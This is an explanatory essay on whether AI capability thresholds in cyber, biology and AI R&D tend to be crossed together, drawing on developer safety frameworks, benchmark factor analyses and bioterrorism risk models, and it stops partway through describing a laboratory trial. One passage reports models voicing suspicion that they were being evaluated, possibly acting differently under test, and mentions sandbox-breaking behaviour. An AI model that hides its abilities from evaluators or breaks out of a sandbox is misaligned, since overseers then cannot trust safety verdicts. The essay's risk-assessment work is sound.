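# Correlated capability thresholds across AI misuse domains, and how to assess cascading risk

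## Capability thresholds and what it means for them to be correlated

A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in advance, at which an AI developer commits to extra safeguards. The large developers set separate thresholds for different dangers. OpenAI, for example, has one pair of thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, another for cyberattacks, and another for a model's ability to speed up AI development. The company tests a new model and reaches a verdict in each area.

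Capability thresholds may be correlated, so that a model that reaches the cyber threshold, for example, is also more likely to reach the biological one. If they are, a company that prepares for one threshold at a time may lack safeguards in several areas at once. How worrying this is depends on why a model would reach the thresholds together, and the possible reasons differ considerably.

### Misuse domains and uplift

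A misuse domain is a kind of harm that a person could cause with an AI system's help. Developers treat cyberattack and biological weapons most fully. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) separates AI research and development (AI R&D) from misuse because it leads to no particular harm of its own, though it could make many other AI risks worse. AI R&D belongs in any discussion of correlation because of this effect on other risks.

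Most misuse thresholds are based on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other tools available. The size of the uplift therefore depends on the baseline. Amazon compares its models with other publicly available research and tools. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline for biology, while Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons is a hypothetical world where the best AI models are those of 2023. With a baseline that old, a model can cross a threshold while adding little to what its immediate predecessor could do.

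The size of the uplift is defined even more vaguely. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, concedes in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that words such as "significant" and "material" leave the decision to each company's judgement. The Forum also leaves open whether to count a small gain for many novices or a large gain for one attacker.

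### Why developers measure ability instead of risk

A developer ultimately wants to limit risk, meaning the likelihood of a harm taken together with its severity. Some industries limit it directly. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). Nobody can calculate the risk from an AI model with much confidence, because that would require estimating how many people would attempt an attack, how often the model would enable an attack that would otherwise fail, and how much damage would follow.

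Training compute, the amount of computation used to make a model, is at the other extreme. Developers can measure it easily and forecast it before training starts, but it is a poor guide to danger. Capability falls in between, since it is more closely related to risk than compute is and easier to test than risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a company decide how much risk is too much, work out roughly how capable a model would have to be to exceed that level, and then base its everyday decisions on capability. They would not let the risk estimate settle a decision alone, partly because companies would have an incentive to produce low estimates.

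Most developers seem to have gone straight to the capability step. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published safety policies, but Anterola and colleagues describe the thresholds as ad hoc and thinly justified. OpenAI's "High" for biology and its "High" for cyber share a label, but no one has shown that they mark the same amount of danger or the same difficulty for a model. Thresholds might therefore look correlated, with models crossing them close together, partly because of where the drafters happened to set them.

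### What the thresholds require

OpenAI uses two levels throughout. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model at High could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one at Critical could open unprecedented new ones. The framework dates from April 2025, but OpenAI restated its Critical cyber threshold in the same terms in August 2026. Anthropic revises more often, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, on a page that the company updated in April 2026. The table paraphrases the September 2025 text, which is also the version that Anterola and colleagues compare.

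| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole production cycle without human intervention. | Non-novel: significantly helps people with basic technical training to obtain and use weapons of catastrophic potential. Novel: stands in for the rare specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need. | Gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm at severe scale. |
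| Cyberattack | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale operations, by automating either attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. Critical: does this unaided against many hardened critical systems, or invents and executes new attack strategies from a general goal. | No threshold. | Gives enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale. |
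| AI R&D | High: has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automates AI R&D. | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress. | Speeds up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates, or fully automates the work of any Google team that improves AI. |

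Google DeepMind defines its cyber threshold by additional expected harm, while OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model can therefore meet OpenAI's High threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's, although the two describe roughly the same danger. A count of threshold crossings across companies will reflect these differences in drafting as well as any real differences between models.

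The AI R&D threshold is the least settled. In its July revision, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research while other sources of progress ran out, leaving the overall pace unchanged. The threshold is meant to mark the point at which progress becomes self-reinforcing, and the company admits that it has been hard to define.

Until early 2026, Anthropic listed cyber operations as a possible serious risk whose threshold it had yet to work out. Version 3.0, in February, dropped the category, as Anterola and colleagues report, and four revisions later it has not returned. Anthropic still guards against cyber misuse. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes safeguards that block most cyber work on its generally available models. A security commentator who read all 186 pages of the company's August risk report concluded, in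 ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), that cyber drove more of the changes in the document than anything else, although it has no chapter. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the likely reason for the omission, that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but still finds it odd. Because Anthropic has no cyber threshold, its formal verdicts on its models cannot show whether cyber and biology capabilities are correlated.

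### Crossings, and correlation between them

A crossing is a developer's or evaluator's judgement that a model has reached a threshold, or that nobody can rule this out. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold. On that basis, it tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the stricter rules.

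Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes judgement even when the tests produce numbers. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI R&D threshold, but added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Mowshowitz, reviewing a later Anthropic model in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains more bluntly that the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel, without stating what score would have triggered the next biological threshold.

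Two threshold crossings are correlated when learning that one has happened changes the probability of the other. People usually mean a positive correlation, where learning of one crossing raises the probability of the other, but the correlation can also be negative, for instance if a developer focused on programming at the expense of biology. Correlation is symmetric and doesn't imply that one crossing causes the other. If a cyber crossing is evidence for a biological one, the reverse is also true, whichever comes first.

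The correlation also depends on which models one compares. Frontier models have improved at nearly everything over the past few years, so almost any two abilities will look related across models from 2023 to 2026. A harder test is whether the relation holds among models of the same generation. Someone who already knows how capable a model is in general might learn a lot more about its biology capabilities from its cyber results, or nothing more. Developers usually face this harder question, because they have the general test scores before the specialist evaluations are finished.

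### Where a correlation could come from

One source of correlation is a common cause, which makes two threshold crossings more likely without either causing the other. More compute, better data and improved training methods could each make a model better at several kinds of work at once. The Frontier Model Forum relies on a link of this kind when it suggests screening models first by compute, then by how far their relevant general capability exceeds that of a reference model, before moving on to specialist tests. This screening works only to the extent that general and dangerous capabilities rise together.

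In a causal cascade, by contrast, one crossing, or the harm that follows it, makes the next crossing more likely. AI R&D is the obvious place for a cascade to start. Anthropic writes that automated AI research alone could accelerate progress until all the other threats on its list develop very quickly. In an earlier version of the policy, from October 2024, it also called AI R&D ability a possible early warning of the ability to automate research in other fields. These claims are separate, though they concern the same threshold. A warning sign can work through a common cause, such as when both abilities draw on the same skill at long technical tasks, whereas acceleration requires someone to use the first ability to produce the second. Keeping a model away from AI research altogether would therefore interrupt the acceleration but not affect the common cause.

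The remaining source of correlation is the testing. Evaluators often use the same methods across domains, so a weakness in one method will bias several results in the same direction. Anthropic found that in its first year under the policy, some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It judged the effect small, but a developer that made this mistake in every domain would underestimate its model in all of them.

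A newer worry is that models may recognise tests and behave differently in them. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's two 5.2 models, Fable and Mythos, voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were under evaluation, and that Anthropic accepts this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, had already listed among the limitations of its assessment the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes. Neither source establishes that a model has hidden a dangerous skill in this way, but they do show that a single fault could affect several tests that appear to be independent.

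When evaluations in different domains share errors, their verdicts become correlated, whether or not the abilities they measure are. Evaluators who discover that they missed a model crossing one threshold therefore have a reason to recheck the others, even if they think cyber skill and biological skill are unrelated.

### Crossings are not harms

A model can cross a threshold without anyone being hurt. For harm to follow, someone has to want to cause it, get access to the model, get past the safeguards and then succeed in the real world. Anterola and colleagues account for this by estimating expected harm (the sum of possible harms, each multiplied by its probability) from the number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds, the damage from a success and how the developer releases the model. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 show why release matters, because they are the same model underneath but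 have different safeguards. Fable's filters block high-risk cyber tasks and most biological research, while Mythos has looser safeguards and Anthropic offers it mainly to organisations it has vetted. The opportunity for misuse therefore differs between them, even though any assessment of the underlying ability applies to both.

The record of misuse so far follows the thresholds only loosely. Anthropic's September 2026 report on its most notable cases covered attempts at cyberattack, surveillance and risky biological research between December 2025 and August 2026. NDTV's *Anthropic Says It Blocked AI Misuse After Its Whistleblower's Safety Warning* reports that all the cases involved older, weaker models than the Fable or Mythos class, except for one campaign to copy a model's capabilities. Anthropic included only cases it noticed and chose to publish, so they are weak evidence of how much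 misuse there is in total.

A lapse at Anthropic provides similar evidence, with a similar caveat. From May 2025 to April 2026, the contractors who supply the company with human feedback used its models without the filters that block dangerous biology. The gap covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse, but the same fault had also switched off the record of flagged conversations.

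Harms can be correlated for reasons unrelated to when a model crosses capability thresholds. A thief who stole a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, could remove its cyber and biological safeguards together, even if the model had crossed those two thresholds a year apart. Conversely, a model could cross both thresholds on the same day without leading to related harms, if exploiting each capability would take different people with different equipment and aims. Evidence that threshold crossings cluster is therefore not enough to show that the resulting harms would cluster too.

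There are roughly three views on how crossing one capability threshold relates to crossing others. Some people think one general ability drives performance in every domain, so a model that crosses one threshold is probably close to the rest. Others think each domain has its own obstacles, such as the practical laboratory skill that biology demands, so a crossing in one domain is weak evidence about another. Still others think one crossing helps cause the next, most plausibly when an AI system becomes good enough at AI research to speed up progress in the other domains.

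## The view that one general ability drives every domain

One reason to expect models to cross capability thresholds in several domains at around the same time is that developers train a single model on an enormous range of text and tasks, rather than one model for biology and another for hacking. When a developer adds compute or improves its methods, scores tend to rise in almost every domain. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Greg Burnham, begins with the table that Google published alongside Gemini 3, which showed the model ahead on nineteen benchmarks (standard tests with fixed questions or tasks).

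If skill at cyberattack and skill in biology depend on the same general ability, the Frontier Model Forum's advice to screen models on general capability first would work well, and crossing a threshold in one domain would be a good reason to prepare safeguards for the others. Most of the evidence for a shared ability comes from statistical analysis of benchmark scores.

### How closely different skills go together

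A rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1, models rank in the same order in coding as in mathematics. At 0, a model's place in one ranking doesn't help predict its place in the other. With many tests, researchers put the correlation for every pair into a correlation matrix, a grid with a row and a column for each test. If the tests measured separate skills, the grid would have visible blocks, with high correlations between two mathematics tests and low ones between a mathematics test and a coding test.

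Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes a grid of rank correlations between AI benchmarks, which it sorts into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". The median correlation is 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on one benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a benchmark in another category nearly as well as on one in the same category.

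A grid for 17 benchmarks contains 136 separate correlations, too many to take in at once. Principal component analysis summarizes them by combining the benchmark scores into weighted sums, called components. The first component is weighted so that models differ on it as much as possible. The second is uncorrelated with the first and captures as much as possible of the remaining differences, and so on. If one ability drove every score, the first component would account for nearly all of the variance, the usual statistical measure of how much scores differ.

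The share of variance that the first component explains depends partly on the number of tests. If every pair of K tests correlates at r, that share is (1 + (K − 1)r)/K. With r at 0.3, it is 44% for five tests but 32% for forty, so a general ability looks somewhat stronger when there are few tests.

### How much a single dimension explains

When Burnham ran this analysis on Epoch's data, the first component captured about half the variance. The benchmarks that weighed heavily in it all had similar positive weights, between 0.19 and 0.30, so the component is close to an average score. Researchers call a dimension like this a general capability factor.

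Other studies have found the same pattern in different data, often more strongly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reviews three earlier analyses. Burnell and colleagues studied 29 models on 34 tasks and identified three factors, which they called language modelling, reasoning and comprehension, but the factors correlated with one another and the statistical fit was poor. Ilić and Gignac tried to group tests by abilities drawn from a theory of human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge. That grouping did not fit the scores of 591 models, and they settled on one factor behind every test, plus a smaller one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. Ruan and colleagues wanted to predict how models would do on new tasks, and their first component explained about 80% of the variance.

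*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports the largest recent analysis. Across 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks, it found a single factor accounting for 75% of the variance. Each benchmark's loading, which is roughly its correlation with the factor, was above 0.76. The table also includes *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), whose main findings appear later.

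| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variance along the main dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | about 80% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ren and colleagues | 26 chat models | 12 | 71% |
| Burnham | those with at least 8 scores | benchmarks created since 2023 | about 50% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

Burnham's analysis has the lowest share and an unusually wide range of tests, including ones for understanding video, operating a computer and playing a factory-building game. This may be a coincidence, but one would expect it if much of the agreement in the other analyses came from testing similar things.

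A general factor is more persuasive if it predicts data that were not used to fit it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tests this with the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single capability number. The paper assumes that a model's score on a benchmark equals σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α controls how sharply scores rise and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50%. The paper fits this equation to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, then compares the capability numbers with a separate measure, the length of task that a model can complete, counted in the time a human would need. The capability numbers accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task length, compared with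 62% for a typical single benchmark.

One number per model therefore carries a lot of information. Ho and colleagues still say that a single number cannot capture everything a model can do, and their prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude models scored higher than predicted on a programming benchmark and lower than predicted on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted on the image benchmark.

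### Hazardous knowledge as an exam subject

None of these benchmarks measures misuse. The study that comes closest is now history, because its models date from 2024 or earlier. Ren and colleagues set out to discover which "safety" benchmarks merely measure general ability under another name. They extracted a capability score for each chat model from twelve ordinary benchmarks, then correlated it with results on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of questions about knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm. The correlation was 0.875 for biology, 0.860 for cyber and 0.811 for chemistry. (The study prints these with a minus sign because it counts hazardous knowledge as less safe.)

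On the same measure, a reading-comprehension benchmark reached 0.888 and a set of graduate-level science questions 0.777. Hazardous knowledge therefore followed the capability score much as other exam subjects did. It followed training compute almost as closely, and for biology slightly more closely.

The study did not report how the three kinds of hazardous knowledge correlate with one another, but its other figures limit what those correlations could be. If biology correlates with general capability at 0.875 and cyber at 0.860 across the same models, biology and cyber must correlate with each other at about 0.51 or higher. If they are related only through general capability, their correlation is the product of the two figures, about 0.75. For models of that period, then, the cyber result alone would have been a good guide to the biology result.

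These tests measured what a model knows. A question with a correct answer is far more like other exam questions than like an attack on a defended network or months of laboratory work. General ability also doesn't drive everything that matters for misuse. Ren and colleagues tested three sets of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model past its own safeguards, and found that resistance tended to fall as capability rose, with correlations between −0.28 and −0.43.

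### One deep ability, or many that rise together

A general factor describes how scores correlate but doesn't explain why. Burnham describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that only look unrelated, so developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, a model can have many independent abilities, each of which takes its own work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want all of these abilities, so developers work on all of them.

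Benchmark scores look roughly the same whether one general ability drives every domain or each domain depends on a separate ability. The history of AI includes examples of both kinds of ability. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models, trained only to predict the next word, surpassed specialised programs at one language task after another.

The second component in Burnham's analysis has positive weights on tests where a model acts as an agent, such as operating a computer, and negative weights on video and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's. Anthropic had focused on agentic coding, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. Burnham counts this as weak evidence for the contingent world, partly because the component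 was only on the border of statistical significance. Burnham sees stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, which they would hardly need if training one skill improved all the others. Even that is not decisive, since training on the specialised data might also improve performance on many other tasks.

In the deep world, a company that trains its model to write better software also makes it better at biology, whether or not it wants to. In the contingent world, crossings of misuse thresholds would cluster only while companies invest in the relevant skills at the same time, and a company could choose to invest less in one of them. The clustering could still be strong, since software and biomedical research are both large markets, but a change in business plans could weaken it.

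Burnham suggests testing this by checking whether the general factor predicts scores on an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained for. Haznitrama and colleagues ran a similar test for another purpose, giving ten models adapted versions of three psychological tests for humans. The combined result correlated with ordinary benchmarks at 0.86, which favours the deep reading. But one part, a set of visual puzzles in which the model completes a pattern of shapes, correlated at only 0.09. This second figure could be a fluke, because the sample was very small and the researchers had switched off step-by-step reasoning for two of the models on the puzzles. If it holds up, a model can be near the top on the usual tests and still be mediocre at something they leave out.

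Kearns argues that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. Psychologists developed the statistical methods for people, who have no equivalent of a parameter count, so the methods don't account for size. Larger models do better on nearly every test, so if an analysis ignores size, the effect of size shows up as "general ability". Burnell and colleagues' comprehension factor, for instance, correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. When Kearns included size in the statistical model, the dominant factor disappeared and more specific capabilities took its place.

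This does not refute the view that threshold crossings cluster, because model size would still be a common cause of them. But the clustering would depend on how developers improve their models. Scaling everything up would bring crossings closer together, whereas further training aimed at one skill might not. Size also cannot be the whole explanation, because it accounted for only a quarter of the variation in the general factor in Ilić and Gignac's data.

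Psychologists have had the same argument about people for more than a century. Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in human scores. As Krakauer recounts, some researchers think this reflects a real property of the brain. Others think that different tests draw on overlapping sets of small skills, or that abilities help one another develop. Either explanation would produce the same correlations without a single cause.

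### Models from the same generation

Comparing old models with new ones inflates the agreement between benchmarks, as Epoch AI acknowledges about its own data. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test will rank the newer of those two higher.

Krakauer tried to remove the effect of progress over time. The analysis used 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, two levels of mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance. Krakauer then subtracted each benchmark's trend over release dates and repeated the analysis on what was left, which is how far each model was ahead of or behind its time. The share fell to 77% and the average correlation to 0.71. Models that were ahead of their time in one subject were usually ahead in the others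 too. This is probably the best evidence for a general ability, because progress over time cannot explain it.

The second half of Krakauer's result is less favourable to this view. The first component's share was 92% among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among seven released from April to September 2024. Krakauer attributes the fall to laboratories moving from a shared recipe of larger models and more data to specialisation, with different architectures, more training on code and the use of tools. For the period after that, Krakauer gives 64% on a set of four benchmarks, but from only four models, too few for a significance test. A second factor was not statistically significant in any period that Krakauer could test.

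If the decline is real and has continued, general scores predict specific abilities less well now than they did in 2023. But the comparison has only seven models on each side, so the decline could easily be noise, and the last testable period ended before any of the threshold crossings of 2025 and 2026.

Krakauer also reports a sign of trade-offs between abilities, but it deserves less weight. After removing the first component, seven of the ten remaining correlations between benchmarks were negative, averaging −0.24, and Krakauer concludes that gains in one ability partly come at the expense of another. However, the average would be about −0.25 even if there were no trade-offs. When five tests count about equally towards an average, a model's deviations from that average must cancel out, so a model that is above it on some tests must be below it on others. There may well be trade-offs between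 cyber and biology training, but these figures are not evidence of them.

A narrower range of ability also weakens correlations, even when the underlying relationship stays the same. The models in Ren and colleagues' study ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to the large models of early 2024. If the correlation of 0.875 between general capability and hazardous biology knowledge reflects a straight-line relationship with constant scatter, it would fall to about 0.67 among models whose general capability varies half as much, and to about 0.41 among those whose general capability varies a quarter as much. A frontier developer comparing its new model with its closest rivals is nearer to the last case.

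The data also have gaps. Some pairs of benchmarks in Epoch's grid have only five models in common. Ho and colleagues had about a fifth of the scores that a complete table would contain. Burnham included models with as few as eight real scores and filled in the missing ones from the five most similar models. Filling in scores this way probably makes models look more consistent than they are, because the estimates can't show where a model would have done unusually well or badly. The models are not independent samples either. Kearns notes that companies may release only those that did well in internal tests, and Ilić and Gignac cut their list from 3,862 models to 591, largely to remove near-duplicates.

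### Rankings across risk areas

The most direct test would be to give the same recent models serious evaluations in several misuse domains and see whether the rankings agree. The closest public attempt is Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025), which reported on 18 models in seven areas: cyberattack, biological and chemical risk, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI R&D, self-replication and collusion. It used yellow lines as early warnings and red lines as intolerable thresholds.

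No model crossed the yellow line for cyberattack or uncontrolled AI R&D. Most crossed it for persuasion, and for biology and chemistry the laboratory could not rule out that most had. These results are compatible with one general ability, even though the same models ended up in different zones, because the laboratory set each yellow line separately. If the line for persuasion is easier to reach, a single ability rising steadily would produce this pattern.

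Comparing how models rank in each domain would test this view better than comparing their risk zones. The latest edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from February, updates five of the seven areas but omits biology and chemistry. It therefore cannot support the most important comparison, whether the models best at cyberattack are also the most dangerous in biology. Several of the other areas measure something other than ability. The AI R&D section, for example, examines whether agents pick up unsafe habits as they add to their own memory and tools. A general ability could exist without predicting how models rank on such measures.

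The new cyber results, at least, can be compared with general ability. Liu and colleagues found a strong correlation between general reasoning and success on self-contained hacking puzzles. There were striking exceptions in a more realistic set of 32 environments, where a model had to find its own way into vulnerable machines. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first of ten models with a score of 0.335, followed by GPT-5.2 with 0.280. Gemini 3 Pro, which was released with that long table of leading scores, came sixth with 0.161, behind three Chinese models. Grok 4 came last with 0.012, well below an open model with only 36 billion parameters. Ho and colleagues had rated Grok 4 level with OpenAI's o3 and not far behind GPT-5 in general capability.

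One cyber benchmark is weak evidence. Every model ran in the same agent software, which may have suited some better than others, and a model that refuses to attack scores zero, just like one that cannot. The report is also inconsistent. According to its text, no model got past the firewalls in the hardest tasks, but its table gives three models points for doing so. Removing those points leaves Gemini sixth and Grok last. Liu and colleagues conclude that planning over many steps matters more than general knowledge in realistic attacks, and that standard benchmarks may therefore understate what a model can do. If they are right, a developer that screens models by general score could miss one that is dangerous in a particular domain.

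### From a correlation to the chance of a second crossing

A correlation between cyber and biology scores describes how models rank against one another, but whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on how high the threshold is. If the scores correlated at 0.8 among current models, that would not mean that a model past the cyber threshold had an 80% chance of crossing the biological one.

In a hypothetical group of 100 models, 30 have crossed the cyber threshold and 5 have crossed the biological one. If the models rank in the same order on both abilities, all 5 are among the 30, so a model past the cyber threshold has a 17% chance of being past the biological one. That is the highest chance any correlation could produce, and it falls to 5% if the rankings are unrelated. In the other direction, if the rankings match, a model past the biological threshold is certain to be past the cyber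 one. The same correlation therefore supports a much stronger inference from the harder threshold to the easier one than the reverse.

When thresholds are low, a model crossing two of them is little evidence that the two abilities have a common cause. If 90 of 100 models cross each threshold, at least 80 must cross both, even if the abilities are unrelated.

Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improve by about 0.55 units a year on their scale, where GPT-4 and GPT-5 are roughly one unit apart. If a single ability drove every domain, models would cross two thresholds 0.2 units apart in difficulty a little over four months apart, and two thresholds a full unit apart almost two years apart. Ho and colleagues did not place any misuse thresholds on the scale, so the real gaps are unknown. But models could cross the thresholds years apart even if one ability explains every score. They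 could also cross them close together if the abilities are separate but the thresholds happen to be within reach at the same time.

Another difficulty is that a relationship measured among weaker models may not hold near the thresholds developers worry about, which few models have reached. General ability might bring a model close to the thresholds in two domains, but progress in one could then stall on something the benchmarks do not measure, such as the physical side of laboratory work.

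A developer whose model does unusually well on general tests therefore has good reason to start its cyber and biology evaluations early. General scores are a much weaker basis for predicting the results of those evaluations, and skipping either one because of a poor general score would be risky.

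## The view that each domain has its own obstacles

A person attacking a company's network can do nearly all of the work on a computer, while a person trying to make a biological weapon also needs materials, equipment, laboratory skill and weeks of experiments that may fail. A model can therefore become much better at cyberattacks without bringing anyone much closer to a biological weapon. People who stress this difference expect models to cross cyber and biological thresholds for separate reasons, so they would infer little about a model's biological capabilities from its crossing a cyber threshold.

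They need not dispute that benchmark scores rise together. The disagreement is about how much of the danger depends on what the benchmarks miss.

### Fast and slow feedback

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and a computer can often check within minutes whether it works. A developer can therefore produce practice tasks in bulk, let a model make thousands of attempts and reward the successful ones. A laboratory experiment, by contrast, can take days, uses up materials and may fail for many reasons that produce the same visible result.

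Cyber scores have risen about as fast as this would suggest. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). A year later, GPT-6 Cyber, a model that OpenAI built for security work, produced working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol produced exploits for 166 with the same testing system.

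Quick attempts also help an attacker who already has the model. If each attempt has a 5% chance of working and the attempts are independent, a program that makes a hundred attempts has a 99% chance of at least one success. Someone with time for only five laboratory attempts has a 23% chance. In practice that chance is probably lower, because a beginner tends to repeat the same mistake.

Some of the progress in cyber, however, is not specific to cyber. OpenAI told Axios that its models had improved partly because they could work on their own for longer. That ability would help with any long job on a computer, including the planning and data analysis in a biology project, but not with hands-on lab work.

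### A chain of required steps

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), by Luca Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI, considers one scenario, in which an individual or a very small group engineers a virus to start an epidemic. Three technical barriers make this very unlikely at present. The attacker has to know which virus could cause an epidemic, have the specialised skill to make it, and plan and carry out the attack without being stopped. An AI system could in principle lower each barrier, by finding or spreading dangerous knowledge, coaching someone through laboratory work, or helping with the plan.

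If every step in a project is necessary, the chance of completing the project is the product of the chances of completing each step, given success in the earlier ones. This product can't exceed its smallest term. Suppose three steps each have a 50% chance of success and a fourth has a 2% chance. The project then succeeds 0.25% of the time. An AI system that made the first three steps certain would get a perfect score on a test of those steps, but it would raise the project's chance of success only to 2%, the most that help with those steps can achieve.

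Righetti quantifies a version of this chain. The model starts with the number of people at each level of training, then estimates how many could make a virus, how many of those would be caught or stopped, how many would try in a given year, how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die. In the main scenario, AI enables an extra 10% of science and technical graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps produce attack plans that an expert panel judges satisfactory. The number of people able to carry out such an attack rises elevenfold, from about 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly probability of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%, partly because most of the newly able people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to try.

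These figures are informed guesses, and the 90% range for the second probability runs from 0.15% to 13%. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model and gave a somewhat lower median of 0.6%. The model's structure is more useful here than its totals. Better hacking would directly change few of its quantities, and Righetti puts the chance that an attack "takes off" at about 20% with or without AI.

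A chain of steps can also make progress look slower than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) points out that errors compound across biological experiments, and suggests that a real shift in capability will come only once the success rate at each step is fairly high. The arithmetic supports this. A project with ten independent steps succeeds about 0.1% of the time if each step works 50% of the time, 35% if each works 90% of the time, and 60% if each works 95% of the time. A model could therefore improve steadily for years with little effect on the final outcome, then have a large effect within one or two releases. Its cyber results would not show how close it was to that change.

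### What written biology tests measure

Developers seldom test the whole chain. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an analysis for Epoch AI, reviews what eight developers had published about their biological tests. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models were already close to full marks on two of the three most common public sets. The exception was a virology troubleshooting test on which experts with internet access average 22% in their own specialities.

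Ho and Berg argue that such scores are informative mainly when they are low. A model that fails a biology exam probably cannot help anyone much, but one that passes may or may not be able to. They list two obstacles that the tests largely ignore. One is physical skill that people learn by doing, which is hard to put into words. The other is access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to get without attracting attention.

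Other tests were hard to interpret because developers published little about them. In one Anthropic trial of written plans, the danger threshold was five times the score of people who used only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so the threshold, taken literally, would be 125%. Ho and Berg say this could make sense if the marking scheme went above 100, but Anthropic had not explained the scheme.

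They still thought Anthropic was largely right to apply stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025, since the company could not rule out that the model would help amateurs. They noted that many people already have laboratory access, and that expert virologists don't seem to consider physical skill much more important than the other bottlenecks.

This weakens the argument from separate obstacles when it is applied to threshold crossings rather than harms. If a company declares a biological threshold crossed because a model does well on written tests and nobody can rule out the other capabilities needed, the difficulty of hands-on work does little to delay the declaration. Companies could declare cyber and biological thresholds crossed at the same time even if the ability to cause harm in the two domains remained years apart.

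### A trial in a real laboratory

The obvious remedy is to test whether AI helps people do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology switched off.

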